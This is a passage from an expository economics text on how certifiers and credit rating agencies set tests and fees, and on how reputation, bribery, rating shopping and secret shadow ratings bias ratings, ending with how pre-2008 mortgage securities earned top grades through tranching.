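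A certifier can earn more from a noisier test. Suppose it gives a third of the good assets and a ninth of the bad ones the same score of 3/4. The owners of all these assets pay to publish their scores, so the share of sellers who pay rises from 1/2 to 5/9 and revenue rises to about 0.28. The certifier cannot add many more bad assets to this group, because buyers would then think better of assets without a published score, and owners with a score of 3/4 might decide not to publish. The best test for the certifier uses a continuous range of scores and guarantees revenue of about 0.32, out of a possible 0.5. Without a publication fee, the certifier would go back to the accurate test.

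*Selling Evidence Bit by Bit* (Haghpanah, Lin and Siegel, 2026) finds that a certifier also does best with accurate tests if it can sell its evidence in parts. Suppose a plot of land has a 3/4 chance of being stable enough to build on, and is worth 1 if it is stable and 0 if it is not. An engineer who offers a single accurate report can be sure of selling it only at a price below 3/16. But if the land is unstable only when it has both sinkholes and loose soil, and each problem has an independent probability of 1/2, the engineer can sell a separate report on each for just under 1/8 and earn almost 1/4 in total. The owner ends up buying both reports because, if buyers expect the owner to have bought only one or neither, the owner gains by secretly buying another, publishing it if it is good and hiding it if it is bad.

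As the number of reports grows, the best set comes to reveal the asset's value completely. In the earlier example with equal probabilities, the guaranteed revenue rises to about 0.35. Haghpanah and colleagues contrast this with work by Kremer, Lichtig and Schreiber (2026), in which the seller chooses one test from a menu and a published result shows which test it was. In that model, the certifier can guarantee itself the same revenue, but the best tests reveal nothing. The profit motive alone therefore does not determine how much buyers learn. In these two models, how much they learn depends on whether a seller can buy extra evidence without buyers noticing.

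### What changes with the assumptions

| Model | What the seller knows | Cost of testing | Who controls publication | What the certifier chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celik and Strausz | The chance of high quality | None | Nobody; results are always public | Full soft information, too little hard information |
| Asseyer and Weksler | Nothing | A small cost to the certifier for each seller | The seller | A precise test that only some sellers buy |
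| *How to Sell Hard Information* | Nothing | None in the main model | The seller, for a fee | Noisy scores |
| Haghpanah and colleagues | Nothing | None | The seller, report by report | Many reports that together reveal the value |
| Harbaugh and Rasmusen | Exact quality | An application cost to the seller | The certifier, once a seller applies | A pass mark or honours scheme, to inform the public |

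A certifier can sell an empty certificate only to sellers who know something about their goods. If buyers can see that an uninformed seller has declined a test, they learn nothing from the refusal and still pay the average price, so the seller has no reason to pay the certifier when information affects only the price. In the models with uninformed sellers, the certifier makes money because buyers cannot see who took a test and suspect that a silent seller is hiding a bad result. Asseyer and Weksler's main finding, that the certifier leaves some sellers untested, still holds if sellers know a little about their goods.

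Costs matter most in Asseyer and Weksler's model. If serving a seller cost nothing, their certifier would earn the same from testing every seller for 0.1 each as from testing five in nine sellers for 0.18 each. Celik and Strausz's certifier tests too little even though tests are free, and real testing costs would probably increase the shortfall.

In Celik and Strausz's model, control over publication makes no difference as long as sellers can prove at no cost what they bought and how the test came out, because unravelling would then force them to publish everything. Control matters a great deal in Asseyer and Weksler's model, where the high fee depends on sellers being able to pass off goods that tested badly as untested.

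The two models also support different policies. Celik and Strausz suggest minimum standards for tests, though they accept that stricter tests may drive weaker sellers away. In their example, if a regulator allowed only perfect tests, the certifier would charge about 0.41 and slightly more than half of sellers would buy. Total value would still rise from 0.33 to about 0.42. In Asseyer and Weksler's example, the certifier is already willing to use a perfect test, and requiring one would rule out the coarser test that gives the market more information. A minimum standard is therefore more promising in markets where most sellers already get certified but the tests are superficial than in markets where few sellers get certified.

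## When fees outweigh reputation

In Lizzeri's model, the certifier keeps to the disclosure rule it announces. A rating agency makes no such binding promise, and nothing in its contract with investors stops it from giving a weak bond a top grade. People usually argue that concern for its reputation stops it. In 2002, Standard & Poor's told the SEC that the value of its ratings business was "wholly dependent on continued market confidence" in its ratings (reported in Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, *The Credit Ratings Game*, 2009).

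### The reputation defence

An issuer pays for a rating because a good one lowers the interest rate that investors demand. If investors stopped trusting an agency's ratings, those ratings would no longer lower that interest rate, and no issuer would pay for them. An agency that rates thousands of issuers therefore risks all its other fees when it inflates a rating to earn one. Cole and Cooley, in *Rating Agencies*, argue that reputation keeps ratings sound even when issuers pay, although some distortion remains because issuers need not reveal the ratings they buy.

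Strausz (2004), in *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, uses the same reasoning to explain why sellers hire outside certifiers. A seller could instead build its own reputation by announcing the quality of its goods truthfully. Suppose that quality is again spread evenly from 0 to 1. A seller with a worthless good gains 1 by claiming that it is perfect, but loses buyers' trust in all later sales, which would have brought in 1/2 each on average. If ten sellers take turns, each waits ten periods for its next sale, so it will stay honest only if it values money one period away at 96 percent or more of its value today. A certifier that serves all ten sellers can stay honest at about 86 percent, because it can take only one bribe at a time and would lose business in every later period.

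The figure of 86 percent comes from comparing the largest bribe with the certifier's honest profit. If testing is free, Strausz's certifier charges 1/4 and earns 1/8 per period, as in the earlier full-disclosure example. Before testing a good, it can secretly offer to certify the good as perfect in exchange for a bribe. A seller with a poor good would get 1/4 without a certificate and 1 with a false one, so the seller will pay up to 3/4. Buyers discover the true quality when they use the good and never trust the certifier again. The bribe equals six periods of honest profit, so only a patient certifier refuses it.

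Strausz finds that a certifier may need to charge more than the monopoly price to stay honest. At a price of 0.29, fewer sellers take the test, so the average uncertified good is better and sells for more. This reduces the largest bribe to 0.71, or 5.8 periods of honest profit. The improvement is tiny in this example, but a low price does far more harm. At a price of 0.1, the largest bribe is 0.9 and the honest profit is only 0.08, so the bribe is worth more than 11 periods of honest profit. Pollrich and Wagner propose a vaguer certificate, which also works by reducing the largest bribe.

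Competition has a similar effect to a low price. Two certifiers that split the market at a price of 1/4 each earn 1/16 per period, but either can still take a bribe of 3/4, which is now worth 12 periods of profit. Strausz concludes that honest certification is a natural monopoly, meaning that one firm can supply it more cheaply than several. In his model, price competition ends with one certifier serving the whole market at the lowest price that keeps it honest. The concentration of the ratings market fits this prediction, but a simpler possible explanation is that regulators recognised only a handful of agencies for decades.

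A bribe can be a favour instead of cash. Enron allegedly rewarded its auditor, Arthur Andersen, with lucrative contracts for other services. If such favours are worth only half what they cost the client, the bribe in the example is worth three periods of profit instead of six, and honesty is easier to sustain. The US Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 separated auditing from consulting to remove this temptation. Strausz points out that the separation may instead make honesty harder to sustain, because it reduces the future profits that an auditor risks by being dishonest.

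### The fee as a bribe

A rating agency's ordinary fee can act like a bribe if it depends on the result. Issuers of mortgage securities typically paid the agency only if they published its rating. Bolton and colleagues base their model, published in final form in 2012, on this arrangement.

In one model, an investment is equally likely to be good or bad. A good one never defaults, and a bad one defaults with probability p. The agency announces its fee, then studies the investment and gets a signal that is correct with probability e, which is between 1/2 and 1. The agency proposes a rating to the issuer, who either pays the fee and publishes the rating or declines it. If a highly rated investment later defaults, investors find out whether the agency had received a bad signal. If it had, they ignore its ratings from then on, and it loses future profits worth ρ, its reputation cost.

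Suppose the agency receives a bad signal. If it proposes a bad rating, the issuer walks away, so the agency earns nothing today but keeps its future profits, ρ. If it proposes a good rating, it collects the fee. Its signal is correct with probability e, in which case the investment really is bad and defaults with probability p. The agency therefore loses ρ with probability e × p. It does better by lying whenever

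fee > e × p × ρ.

An agency with a good signal has no reason to lie, since the truthful rating is the one the issuer will buy. The agency therefore gives every investment a good rating if its fee is above the threshold, and always rates truthfully if its fee is below it.

If e = 0.9, p = 0.2 and ρ = 10, the expected cost of a lie is 0.9 × 0.2 × 10 = 1.8, so an agency that charges 1.5 tells the truth. In a boom, house prices rise and struggling borrowers can sell or refinance, so fewer bad investments default. If this lowers p to 0.1, the expected cost of a lie falls to 0.9, and the agency now inflates its ratings even though its fee and its staff's scruples haven't changed. A boom may also raise ρ by making the agency expect more future business, but in this example ρ would have to rise from 10 to almost 17 before the agency told the truth again.

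The threshold also depends on how good the agency's analysis is, because an agency with a crude model can reasonably hope that its bad signal is wrong. If e is 0.6 instead of 0.9, the expected cost of a lie in normal times is 1.2, and a fee of 1.5 is enough to make the agency inflate its rating.

In Strausz's model, sellers pay for the test whatever it shows, so a higher price mostly adds to the profits that an honest certifier would lose by cheating. This makes the certifier more honest, up to a point. A higher fee makes this agency less honest because it earns the fee only when it gives a good rating. If issuers paid up front, the agency would no longer have this reason to inflate ratings, but issuers could still hide bad results.

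### Trusting investors and large clients

If all investors knew that an agency gave everything a good rating, they would ignore its ratings, and no issuer would pay for one. Bolton and colleagues therefore assume that some investors are trusting and take ratings at face value, without allowing for the agency's incentives. The others work out what the agency is doing. Trusting investors need not be foolish. A pension fund manager whose pay hardly depends on the fund's returns has little reason to spend months checking a complicated security, and investment rules may require only that its rating be high enough.

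The most an issuer will pay for an inflated rating depends on the share of investors who are trusting. Suppose an issue would sell for 6 without a rating and for 10 with a good rating that every investor believed. If 75 percent of investors are trusting and the others refuse to buy at the higher price, the issuer takes in 7.5 with the rating. The inflated rating is then worth 1.5, which is below the threshold of 1.8, so the agency stays honest. If 85 percent are trusting, the inflated rating is worth 2.5, and the agency lies. A rating from an honest agency would be worth more than an inflated one because all investors would believe it, but charging more than 1.8 for it would give the agency a reason to lie.

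Bolton and colleagues suggest that investors trust ratings more in booms, when defaults are rare and careful checking seems to bring little reward. A boom would then raise the fee for an inflated rating and lower the agency's chance of being caught. Trust does most harm when investors overestimate the agency's accuracy, because they then pay for better analysis than the agency did, while its risk of exposure depends on its actual work.

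Large clients give an agency even more reason to lie. Suppose an issuer who gets a bad rating on one deal takes its next two deals elsewhere, and each would have brought the agency a profit of 0.5. The agency then loses 2.5 by refusing a good rating, not just the fee of 1.5, so it lies even in normal times. Banks that arranged mortgage securities had this sort of influence. In a sample of subprime RMBS deals that the SEC examined, 12 arrangers accounted for 80 percent of the business, and for CDOs built from subprime debt, 11 arrangers accounted for 92 percent of the deals.

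### Why a second agency can make matters worse

Lizzeri found that competition can force certifiers to reveal everything. But in Bolton and colleagues' model, adding a second agency can leave the market worse off even if both agencies tell the truth.

Each agency has its own signal of an investment's quality, and the issuer sees both reports before deciding which to buy. If each signal is right 90 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the agencies disagree about 18 percent of investments. When they disagree, the investment is as likely to be bad as good. The issuer publishes only the good rating, and trusting investors, who draw no conclusion from the missing one, believe the investment has a 90 percent chance of being good. They buy too much at too high a price. More careful investors realise that the second agency must have found something wrong, so they stay out. With a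 single truthful agency, an investment with a good rating would have the 90 percent chance of being good that trusting investors expect.

The two results on competition differ because they assume different buyers. All of Lizzeri's buyers think worse of a good that lacks a certificate, so a seller cannot gain by hiding bad news. In Bolton and colleagues' market, a second rating still adds information, but the issuer can hide it from the trusting investors who need it most. This argument against competition would not hold if there were no trusting investors, because issuers would then gain nothing from hiding a rating, or if issuers had to buy and publish both ratings.

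Competition can still help if it makes agencies honest. A second good rating adds less to the price than the first, so two agencies can each charge less than one could. Suppose that a lone agency could charge 2.5 for an inflated rating, but that two agencies could charge only 0.5 each. The lone agency inflates because its fee is above 1.8, the threshold at which inflating becomes worthwhile. If sharing the market halves what each agency would lose from a damaged reputation, from 10 to 5, the threshold falls to 0.9. The fee of 0.5 is still below that, so both agencies tell the truth, which serves investors better than a single agency that inflates.

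Bolton and colleagues doubt that this case matters much, because low fees also leave an agency with less to lose. In a two-period version of their model, they set the reputation cost equal to the profits an agency would lose in the second period. The agency always inflates ratings in that period because it has no later business to protect. The fee then appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. An agency tells the truth in the first period only if it values the second more than 1/(e × p) times as much as the first. With the numbers above, that threshold is 5.6 in normal times and 11.1 in a boom, whether the market has one agency or two. However, two periods are too few to settle how competition affects ratings, and the result is less definite in a model with an unlimited future.

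### Reputation built up and then spent

Treating the loss from a damaged reputation as fixed ignores the possibility that an agency builds trust in order to exploit it. *Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) models an agency whose reputation changes with its record. Investors don't know whether the agency would never lie or would lie when lying is profitable. An agency of the second kind may report accurately until investors trust it, then sell inflated ratings. If complex products provide a major share of its income, it always inflates ratings once its reputation is good enough. A long record of accurate ratings is therefore weaker evidence that an agency is honest now than the reputation defence implies.

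They also find that reputation does restrain the agency if enough of its income comes from other work. The threshold rule shows why the mix of income matters. Suppose an agency's corporate bond business contributes 7 to its reputation cost, and future mortgage business contributes twice the current fee for rating a mortgage security. At a fee of 1.5, the reputation cost is 10 and the agency tells the truth. If the fee doubles to 3, the reputation cost rises only to 13 and the threshold to 2.34, which is below the fee, so the agency inflates its rating. Moody's tripled its profits between 2002 and 2006, as structured products boomed. This argument assumes that investors who catch a lie about mortgage securities also stop trusting the agency's corporate ratings. If they still trust those ratings, the corporate business does nothing to deter the agency from inflating mortgage ratings.

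Mathis and colleagues find some evidence that fees outweighed reputation. The share of subprime RMBS rated AAA rose over the eight years they examined, even after they allowed for other factors. However, agencies that honestly believed house prices would keep rising could have produced the same pattern.

Bar-Isaac and Shapiro (2010), in *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, show that ratings can deteriorate in a boom without anybody lying. In their model, a rating agency decides how much to spend on analysts. All analysts recognise a good investment, but better-paid analysts are more likely to spot a bad one. Investors abandon the agency permanently the first time an investment with a good rating defaults.

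When an analyst spots a bad investment, the agency forgoes the fee but avoids the risk of a damaging default. With a fee of 1.5, future business worth 10 and a default probability of 0.2, spotting it is worth 0.2 × 10 − 1.5 = 0.5 to the agency, which will spend up to that amount on finding it. If the default probability falls to 0.1, the value is −0.5, and the agency would rather not know. Bolton and colleagues use almost the same comparison to model whether an agency lies, while here it determines how hard the agency looks.

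Ratings become less accurate in booms because fees rise, defaults become rarer and good analysts cost more to keep. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro quote an S&P employee who wrote in October 2006 of a "severe understaffing situation", and a newspaper report that banks were luring analysts away with million-dollar pay packages. The fall in accuracy is smaller if people expect the boom to last, because the agency has more future profit to protect, and larger if they expect a recession soon.

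A permanent rise in fees has an uncertain effect on accuracy because it increases both the immediate gain from issuing inaccurate ratings and the future income an agency would lose if its reputation suffered. A temporary rise mainly increases the immediate gain. Default rates may not reveal a decline in accuracy. Analysts miss more bad investments in a boom, but each one is less likely to default, so the default rate among highly rated securities can stay low while the ratings get worse.

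Bar-Isaac and Shapiro also add a second agency to their model. Competition gives each agency an additional reward for accuracy, because an agency that keeps its reputation while its rival loses its own becomes a monopolist. But each agency earns less while both survive. Accuracy can be higher with one agency or with two, depending on the model's parameter values, so the case against competition rests more on issuers hiding ratings than on rivalry's effect on agencies' honesty.

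### Whether investors can recognise a lie

All these models assume that investors can identify a bad rating after the event. In Strausz's model, buyers discover the exact quality of every good they use. Bolton and colleagues assume that a default reveals what signal the agency had received, which they call "somewhat extreme". They justify this by supposing that the issuer also has some idea of the investment's quality and takes more care to protect part of its value when it expects trouble. The amount that investors recover after a default would then show whether the investment had looked bad from the start. Real investors would struggle to tell, since the amount recovered also depends on house prices, courts and luck.

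Reputation is a weaker defence if investors don't recognise every lie that ends in default. If they recognise only half, the expected cost of a lie in normal times falls from 1.8 to 0.9, so a fee of 1.5 leads to inflated ratings even without a boom.

Investors could avoid the problem by punishing every default after a good rating, as they do in Bar-Isaac and Shapiro's model, but this also punishes honest agencies. When e is 0.9 and p is 0.2, an honest good rating has a 2 percent chance of ending in default. If defaults are independent, an honest agency that issues 50 good ratings has about a 36 percent chance of avoiding any defaults. An agency that expects to lose its reputation through bad luck has less reason to protect it.

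Counting defaults over many ratings is a fairer way to judge an agency. Among 100 investments with good ratings, an honest agency would expect 2 defaults, while an agency that rates everything as good would expect 10. If defaults were independent, investors could usually tell the two agencies apart. But mortgage securities tend to fail together when house prices fall, so a thousand ratings may provide little more evidence than one. In October 2008 Deven Sharma, the president of S&P, told Congress that the agency's data and assumptions had "significantly underestimated the severity" of events. Either an honest agency with a poor model or a dishonest agency could have made that statement.

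Even when investors recognise a lie, they have to be able to punish it. Andersen lost its clients and collapsed after the Enron scandal, as the reputation defence predicts. Nothing similar happened to the large rating agencies after 2008. They lost fees when the market for structured products dried up, but an honest agency would have lost the same business, so the prospect of that loss gave no agency a reason to be honest. Laws and investment rules that required ratings also made it hard for investors and issuers to do without them. The reputation cost of inflating mortgage ratings was therefore probably well below the total value of the agencies' future profits.

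After a procedural mistake, S&P lost its place in a large part of the market for rating securities backed by commercial property loans. According to Baghai and Becker, in *Reputations and Credit Ratings*, it then eased its standards relative to other agencies, and issuers began to hire it for more deals again, though fewer than before. The mistake did not involve inflated ratings, so the episode does not show how investors respond to dishonest ratings. It does suggest that an agency with a damaged reputation can win back business by being more lenient, because issuers, not investors, choose which agency to hire.

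## How honest ratings become biased when issuers choose which to publish

Published ratings can be too high even if every agency rates carefully and honestly, because issuers often see ratings before investors do and choose which ones to publish. This practice is called rating shopping. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) argues that it became a serious problem only when issuers began selling large amounts of debt that was hard to rate.

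Ratings shopping depends on shadow ratings. Before a bank issues a structured security, it shows the proposed deal to an agency, which privately tells the bank what rating to expect. If the bank dislikes this shadow rating, it can leave it unpublished and try another agency. Farhi, Lerner and Tirole (2013) mention in *Fear of Rejection?* that the bank may pay the first agency a "break-up fee" for its work.

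### The best of several honest ratings

Suppose two agencies rate the same bond. Each is right on average, but their ratings have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one notch, so about two ratings in three fall within a notch of the truth. The higher rating equals the average of the two plus half the gap between them. The average is unbiased, but the gap averages 1.13 notches, so an issuer who always publishes the higher rating overstates the bond's quality by about 0.56 notches on average.

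When an issuer publishes the better of two ratings, the bias is σ/√π, where σ is the standard deviation of each rating's error. Skreta and Veldkamp's working paper gives σ/π, which is too low. The bias is proportional to σ, so if σ is only 0.2 notches, the published rating is too high by just 0.11 notches on average.

| Ratings the issuer sees | Average bias of the best one (error of 1 notch) | Average bias of the best one (error of 0.2 notches) | Chance that a bond one notch below AAA gets at least one AAA (error of 1 notch) |
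|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.11 | 29% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.17 | 40% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.23 | 58% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.31 | 82% |

The last column assumes that the bond gets an AAA if an agency overrates it by at least one notch. Each agency would refuse the bond an AAA five times out of six, but an issuer with ten agencies to choose from can usually find one that would grant it.

Adding agencies therefore makes the bias worse, or leaves it unchanged if issuers do not approach the new ones. Competition may also make shadow ratings cheaper, which would encourage issuers to collect more of them. In Bolton and colleagues' model, adding a second honest agency did harm for the same reason.

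The bias is smaller if the agencies tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, perhaps because they use similar models and data, the better of two ratings is too high by only 0.25 notches on average. But if all the agencies underestimate how many borrowers will default together, every rating will be too high, and an issuer who publishes them all will still mislead investors.

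### Why complexity triggers the bias

Issuers had paid for ratings since the early 1970s, but widespread complaints about inflated ratings came about thirty years later. If ratings shopping caused the inflation, something must have changed in between. Skreta and Veldkamp argue that issuers began to sell more complex assets, which they define as assets whose ratings contain more noise. Sales of CDOs built from structured debt rose from under $10 billion in 2000 to nearly $200 billion in 2006.

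In their model, an issuer with two ratings can make the asset look better by hiding the lower one. But publishing both gives investors more information, and because they dislike risk, they pay more for an asset they understand better. If the two ratings are close together, the added information can raise the price by more than the slightly lower average reduces it. If they are far apart, as ratings of complex assets often are, the issuer does better by hiding the lower one.

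Complexity increases investors' overvaluation only up to a point, because they pay less attention to ratings they know to be unreliable. Suppose the true quality of a class of bonds varies with a standard deviation of two notches, and the issuer always gets two ratings and publishes the better one. Investors know how noisy ratings are but don't know that the issuer selected the one they see. If the rating error is 0.2 notches, they follow the rating almost completely and overvalue the bond by 0.11 notches. With an error of one notch, they give the rating a weight of 80 percent and overvalue the bond by 0.45 notches. The overvaluation peaks at 0.56 notches when the error is two notches. With an error of six notches, the published rating is 3.4 notches too high on average, but investors give it a weight of only 10 percent, so they overvalue the bond by 0.34 notches.

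As ratings become noisier in Skreta and Veldkamp's numerical example, a typical issuer first buys one rating, then two, then one again and finally none. It stops because a very noisy rating affects the price too little to be worth its fee.

An issuer who can shop for ratings may also make a product more complex on purpose, because complexity makes ratings noisier and so gives the issuer a wider range to choose from. In the example above, raising the error from 0.2 notches to one notch increases the overvaluation by 0.34 notches. The issuer gains if this outweighs the discount that investors demand for the added uncertainty. If issuers had to publish every rating, the extra noise would only make investors less certain, so an issuer would prefer the simplest product that served its purpose.

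Skreta and Veldkamp point out that complex CDOs defaulted far more often than ordinary corporate bonds with the same ratings. This fits their theory, but it fits a shared modelling mistake just as well, and also deliberate inflation by the agencies. In a shorter essay, *Did Asset Complexity Trigger Ratings Bias?* (2009), they acknowledge that complexity makes such inflation easier, since an agency that has to use its judgement can defend many different ratings.

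### Investors who allow for hidden ratings

Shopping raises prices only if investors do not allow for it. Investors who knew they were seeing the better of two ratings could subtract 0.56 notches and be right on average. If they went further and assumed the worst about any rating an issuer withheld, unravelling would force issuers to publish every rating. Skreta and Veldkamp rule out both responses by assuming that investors treat each published rating as if the issuer had not selected it.

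An investor who knows that the issuer chose which rating to publish may even prefer that rating to a random one. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) shows that selection makes evidence more useful to such an investor when errors are normally distributed, because the best of several ratings varies less than a single rating does. In the example with an error of one notch, an investor who corrects the better of two ratings for selection is left with an error of about 0.83 notches. Averaging both ratings would reduce the error further, to 0.71 notches.

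Skreta and Veldkamp reply that investors had no history that could have taught them about the bias. Most of their experience came from simple bonds, whose ratings hardly differed between agencies and so gave issuers little reason to shop around. If investors did not notice that the new products were harder to rate, they would reasonably keep trusting ratings until enough of those products had failed. That could take a long time, since mortgage securities tend to succeed or fail together.

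This reply does not fit the model perfectly, because investors in the model know how noisy the ratings are and so ignore very noisy ones, whereas the reply works only if they missed the increase in noise. Investors who mistook complex products for simple ones would follow the ratings more closely, and the overvaluation would be larger than the model implies. The lack of history is also a better explanation of why investors could not measure the bias than of why they would assume it was zero. Professional buyers who knew how banks obtained ratings could have guessed the direction of the bias.

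Some evidence suggests that investors correct for ratings shopping in markets they know well. *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?* (2019) finds that buyers of corporate bonds demanded higher yields when the published ratings came from agencies that tended to favour the issuer. Corporate bonds have a long record of ratings and defaults, so this result does not contradict the claim that buyers of new mortgage products were misled. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2024) reports a laboratory experiment in which some participants did not fully account for the selection of the evidence they saw.

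### When investors cannot count the ratings

To correct a published rating, an investor needs to know how many others the issuer saw. Suppose half of issuers get one rating, half get five, and each publishes only its best. The average bias is 0.58 notches. Investors who subtract this amount from every rating undervalue the first group's bonds by 0.58 notches and overvalue the second group's by the same amount. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) describes the more general problem that evidence is harder to interpret when the audience cannot verify how much of it the sender had.

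*Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias* (Sangiorgi and Spatt, 2015) shows that this uncertainty can do damage even if all investors are fully rational. In its numerical example, a project costs 1 and pays 2 if it is good and nothing if it is bad. Four projects in ten are good, but nobody, including the issuer, knows which. Each of two agencies gives an honest rating, high or low, that is right 90 percent of the time. After one high rating, the project is worth 1.71 on average. A high and a low rating cancel out, so the project is worth 0.80 on average, less than it costs, and the issuer should abandon it.

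If investors can see which agencies the issuer has contacted, they assume that any missing rating is low, so the issuer has no reason to shop. It buys one rating and goes ahead only if that rating is high.

If issuers' contacts with raters are secret, an issuer with one high rating buys a second 68 percent of the time and hides the second if it is low. Investors who see a single high rating calculate a 31 percent chance of a hidden low one, and they pay 1.43. This price is right on average, but it lets an issuer with a hidden low rating sell a project worth only 0.80 for 1.43. The project costs 1, so bad investments go ahead. Issuers who stopped at one high rating bear the cost, because they receive 1.43 for projects worth 1.71.

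Rating agencies gain when investors cannot see which ratings an issuer has bought. If investors expect an issuer to have only one rating, a second rating that it can hide is worth about 0.20 to the issuer, even though the information would improve investment decisions by only 0.04. Sangiorgi and Spatt find that an agency that can choose whether to reveal its contacts with issuers may prefer secrecy because it can then charge more. Issuers as a group can end up worse off because they pay for ratings they would not buy if investors could see the purchases.

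### Why certifiers keep rejections secret

Sellers can want secrecy even when certifiers make no mistakes, as in Farhi and colleagues' model. Some certifiers in the model have higher standards than others, so a seller whose product fails a demanding test can quietly take it to a more lenient one, much as economists submit a rejected paper to a less prestigious journal.

Suppose a product is equally likely to be worth 100 or 40 to buyers, and the seller does not know which. A demanding certifier passes only the better products, while a lenient one passes both. Both tests are free, but a seller can take only one per period, and waiting a period costs 10 percent of the price. If every seller goes straight to the lenient certifier, certified products sell for 70. A single seller who secretly tries the demanding certifier first gets 100 half the time. If rejected, the seller gets 70 one period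 later, which is worth 63 today. This strategy earns 81.5 on average, so every seller adopts it.

Buyers then realise that products with a certificate from the lenient certifier have been rejected by the demanding one, and they pay only 40 for them. Sellers now earn 68 on average, less than the 70 they would have earned if nobody had tried the demanding certifier. But no seller can do better by going straight to the lenient one, because buyers would assume that the product had already been rejected.

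Public rejections would solve the sellers' problem. A seller who tried the demanding certifier first would get 100 or, after a rejection and a delay, the equivalent of 36. The average of 68 is less than the 70 available from the lenient certifier, so sellers would go straight to the lenient one. But buyers would learn less, because good and mediocre products would carry the same certificate. In Farhi and colleagues' model, compulsory transparency never harms sellers as a group, but it can help or harm buyers. They note that the case for transparency is stronger if buyers are naive.

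A demanding certifier that published its rejections would lose customers to one that did not. The College Board, which runs the SAT, a US university entrance test, sent colleges all of a student's scores until 2009, when it began to let students choose which to send, as the rival ACT had long done. The head of admissions at Stanford asked whether the Board had made the change for students or because it feared losing market share.

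Farhi and colleagues conclude that secrecy among competing certifiers arises because sellers choose the certifier, not because they pay it. They find the same result when buyers pay the fees but sellers still decide where to apply.

### The difficulty of compulsory publication

One remedy is to make issuers publish every rating they receive. Sangiorgi and Spatt's argument suggests that a weaker rule would be enough, since investors who knew only which agencies an issuer had contacted would draw the right conclusion from a missing rating. In 2009 the SEC proposed requiring the disclosure of preliminary ratings but did not adopt the rule. The rules that took effect in June 2015 required disclosure only once an issuer had decided to buy and publish a rating.

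Such a rule could also discourage useful testing. *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Herresthal, 2022) studies an agent who tests a product's safety for a decision maker with stricter standards. In some circumstances, both are better off if the agent can test in secret and choose what to disclose. But the model assumes that the two would agree on what to do if they knew the truth. An issuer who wants to sell a bad security at a high price would not agree with the investor, so the result is a weak defence of secret shadow ratings.

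A rule requiring issuers to disclose all their ratings would be hard to enforce, because an analyst can tell a banker informally how the agency would probably view a certain kind of deal without issuing a rating in the legal sense. Skreta and Veldkamp doubt that American law could forbid such conversations, because a court might treat the ban as a restriction on free speech. Requiring issuers to disclose their contacts with agencies instead would also be hard to enforce, since a regulator would have to decide which conversations count.

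Issuers can also change the security itself. An agency may tell a bank that replacing a few of the riskier loans would earn the rating it wants. The bank makes the change and issues a slightly different security, so the original rating no longer applies to anything on the market. A disclosure rule would miss that rating if it covered only the final security. Extending the rule to every draft would require distinguishing banks that had made their product safer from those that had changed it just enough to hide a bad rating.

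## How mortgage securities obtained top ratings before 2008

A bank putting together a mortgage security, known as the arranger, could usually work out in advance what a rating agency would accept, so it could redesign the security to reach a target rating. It tried a design on the agency's model, adjusted the loans or the tranches, and tried again. Three official investigations later examined this process. The SEC investigated Moody's, S&P and Fitch and reported in July 2008. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to establish the causes of the crisis, collected figures on ratings in *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis* (2010). The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* in April 2011, after a two-year inquiry that left out Fitch, according to Insurance Journal (2011).

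### From the lender to the investor

A subprime mortgage is a home loan to a borrower who does not meet the credit standards of Fannie Mae and the other government-sponsored agencies that buy mortgages from banks. According to *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009), lenders made $96.8 billion of these loans in 1996 and about $600 billion in 2006, when they accounted for 22 percent of all new mortgages. Over the same decade, loans grew relative to house values, more borrowers took out a second loan on the same house, and more lenders accepted little or no proof of income.

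Since the government-sponsored agencies would not buy subprime loans, lenders sold them to Wall Street banks. A typical deal went through five steps:

1. The arranger bought several thousand loans and moved them into a separate company, so that investors would not depend on the arranger's own solvency.
2. It proposed a set of tranches and sent data on each loan to one or more rating agencies.
3. The agency estimated how much the pool might lose and how much protection each tranche needed to earn a given grade.
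4. The arranger resized the tranches or swapped some loans until the grades came out as it wanted.
5. It sold the tranches to pension funds, insurers, banks and other investors.

Between 2000 and 2007, Moody's alone rated $4.7 trillion of RMBS and $736 billion of CDOs, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. Fitch reported in 2007 that about 60 percent of structured products worldwide were rated AAA, compared with less than 1 percent of corporate issues. Tranching can turn most of a risky pool into safe claims, so this difference alone doesn't show that the ratings were inflated.

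### A safe claim on two risky loans

Coval and colleagues use an example of two loans to explain how mortgage securities obtained top ratings. Each loan pays $1 or nothing and has a 10 percent chance of default. An arranger pools the loans and sells two claims of $1 each. The junior claim takes the first loss, so it fails if either loan defaults, while the senior claim fails only if both do.

If the defaults are independent, both loans default 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent of the time, and at least one defaults 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19 percent of the time. The senior claim is therefore one-tenth as likely to fail as either loan. If the loans always default together, both claims fail 10 percent of the time and the arranger gains nothing by pooling them. Between these extremes, the probability that both loans default is p² + ρp(1 − p), where p is each loan's default probability and ρ is the correlation between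 the defaults.

| Default correlation | Senior claim fails | Junior claim fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1% | 19% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 17.2% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 14.5% |
| 1 (always together) | 10% | 10% |

The two failure rates add up to 20 percent in every row because tranching moves losses between investors without reducing them. An agency could know the loans' default rate exactly and still misjudge the senior claim's failure rate by a factor of ten.

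With a third loan and a third claim, and again assuming the loans default independently, the senior claim fails 0.1 percent of the time, the middle one 2.8 percent and the junior one 27.1 percent. Two thirds of the claims are safer than the loans behind them. In a pool of thousands of loans, the safe share can be much larger if the loans do not default together.

Rating agencies had little practice in estimating the correlation between defaults. Their expertise came from rating the bonds of single companies, which they could do without asking whether two companies would fail in the same year. They also had little historical data, since large-scale subprime lending was recent and had taken place mostly while house prices were rising.

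### Finding a buyer for the lower tranches

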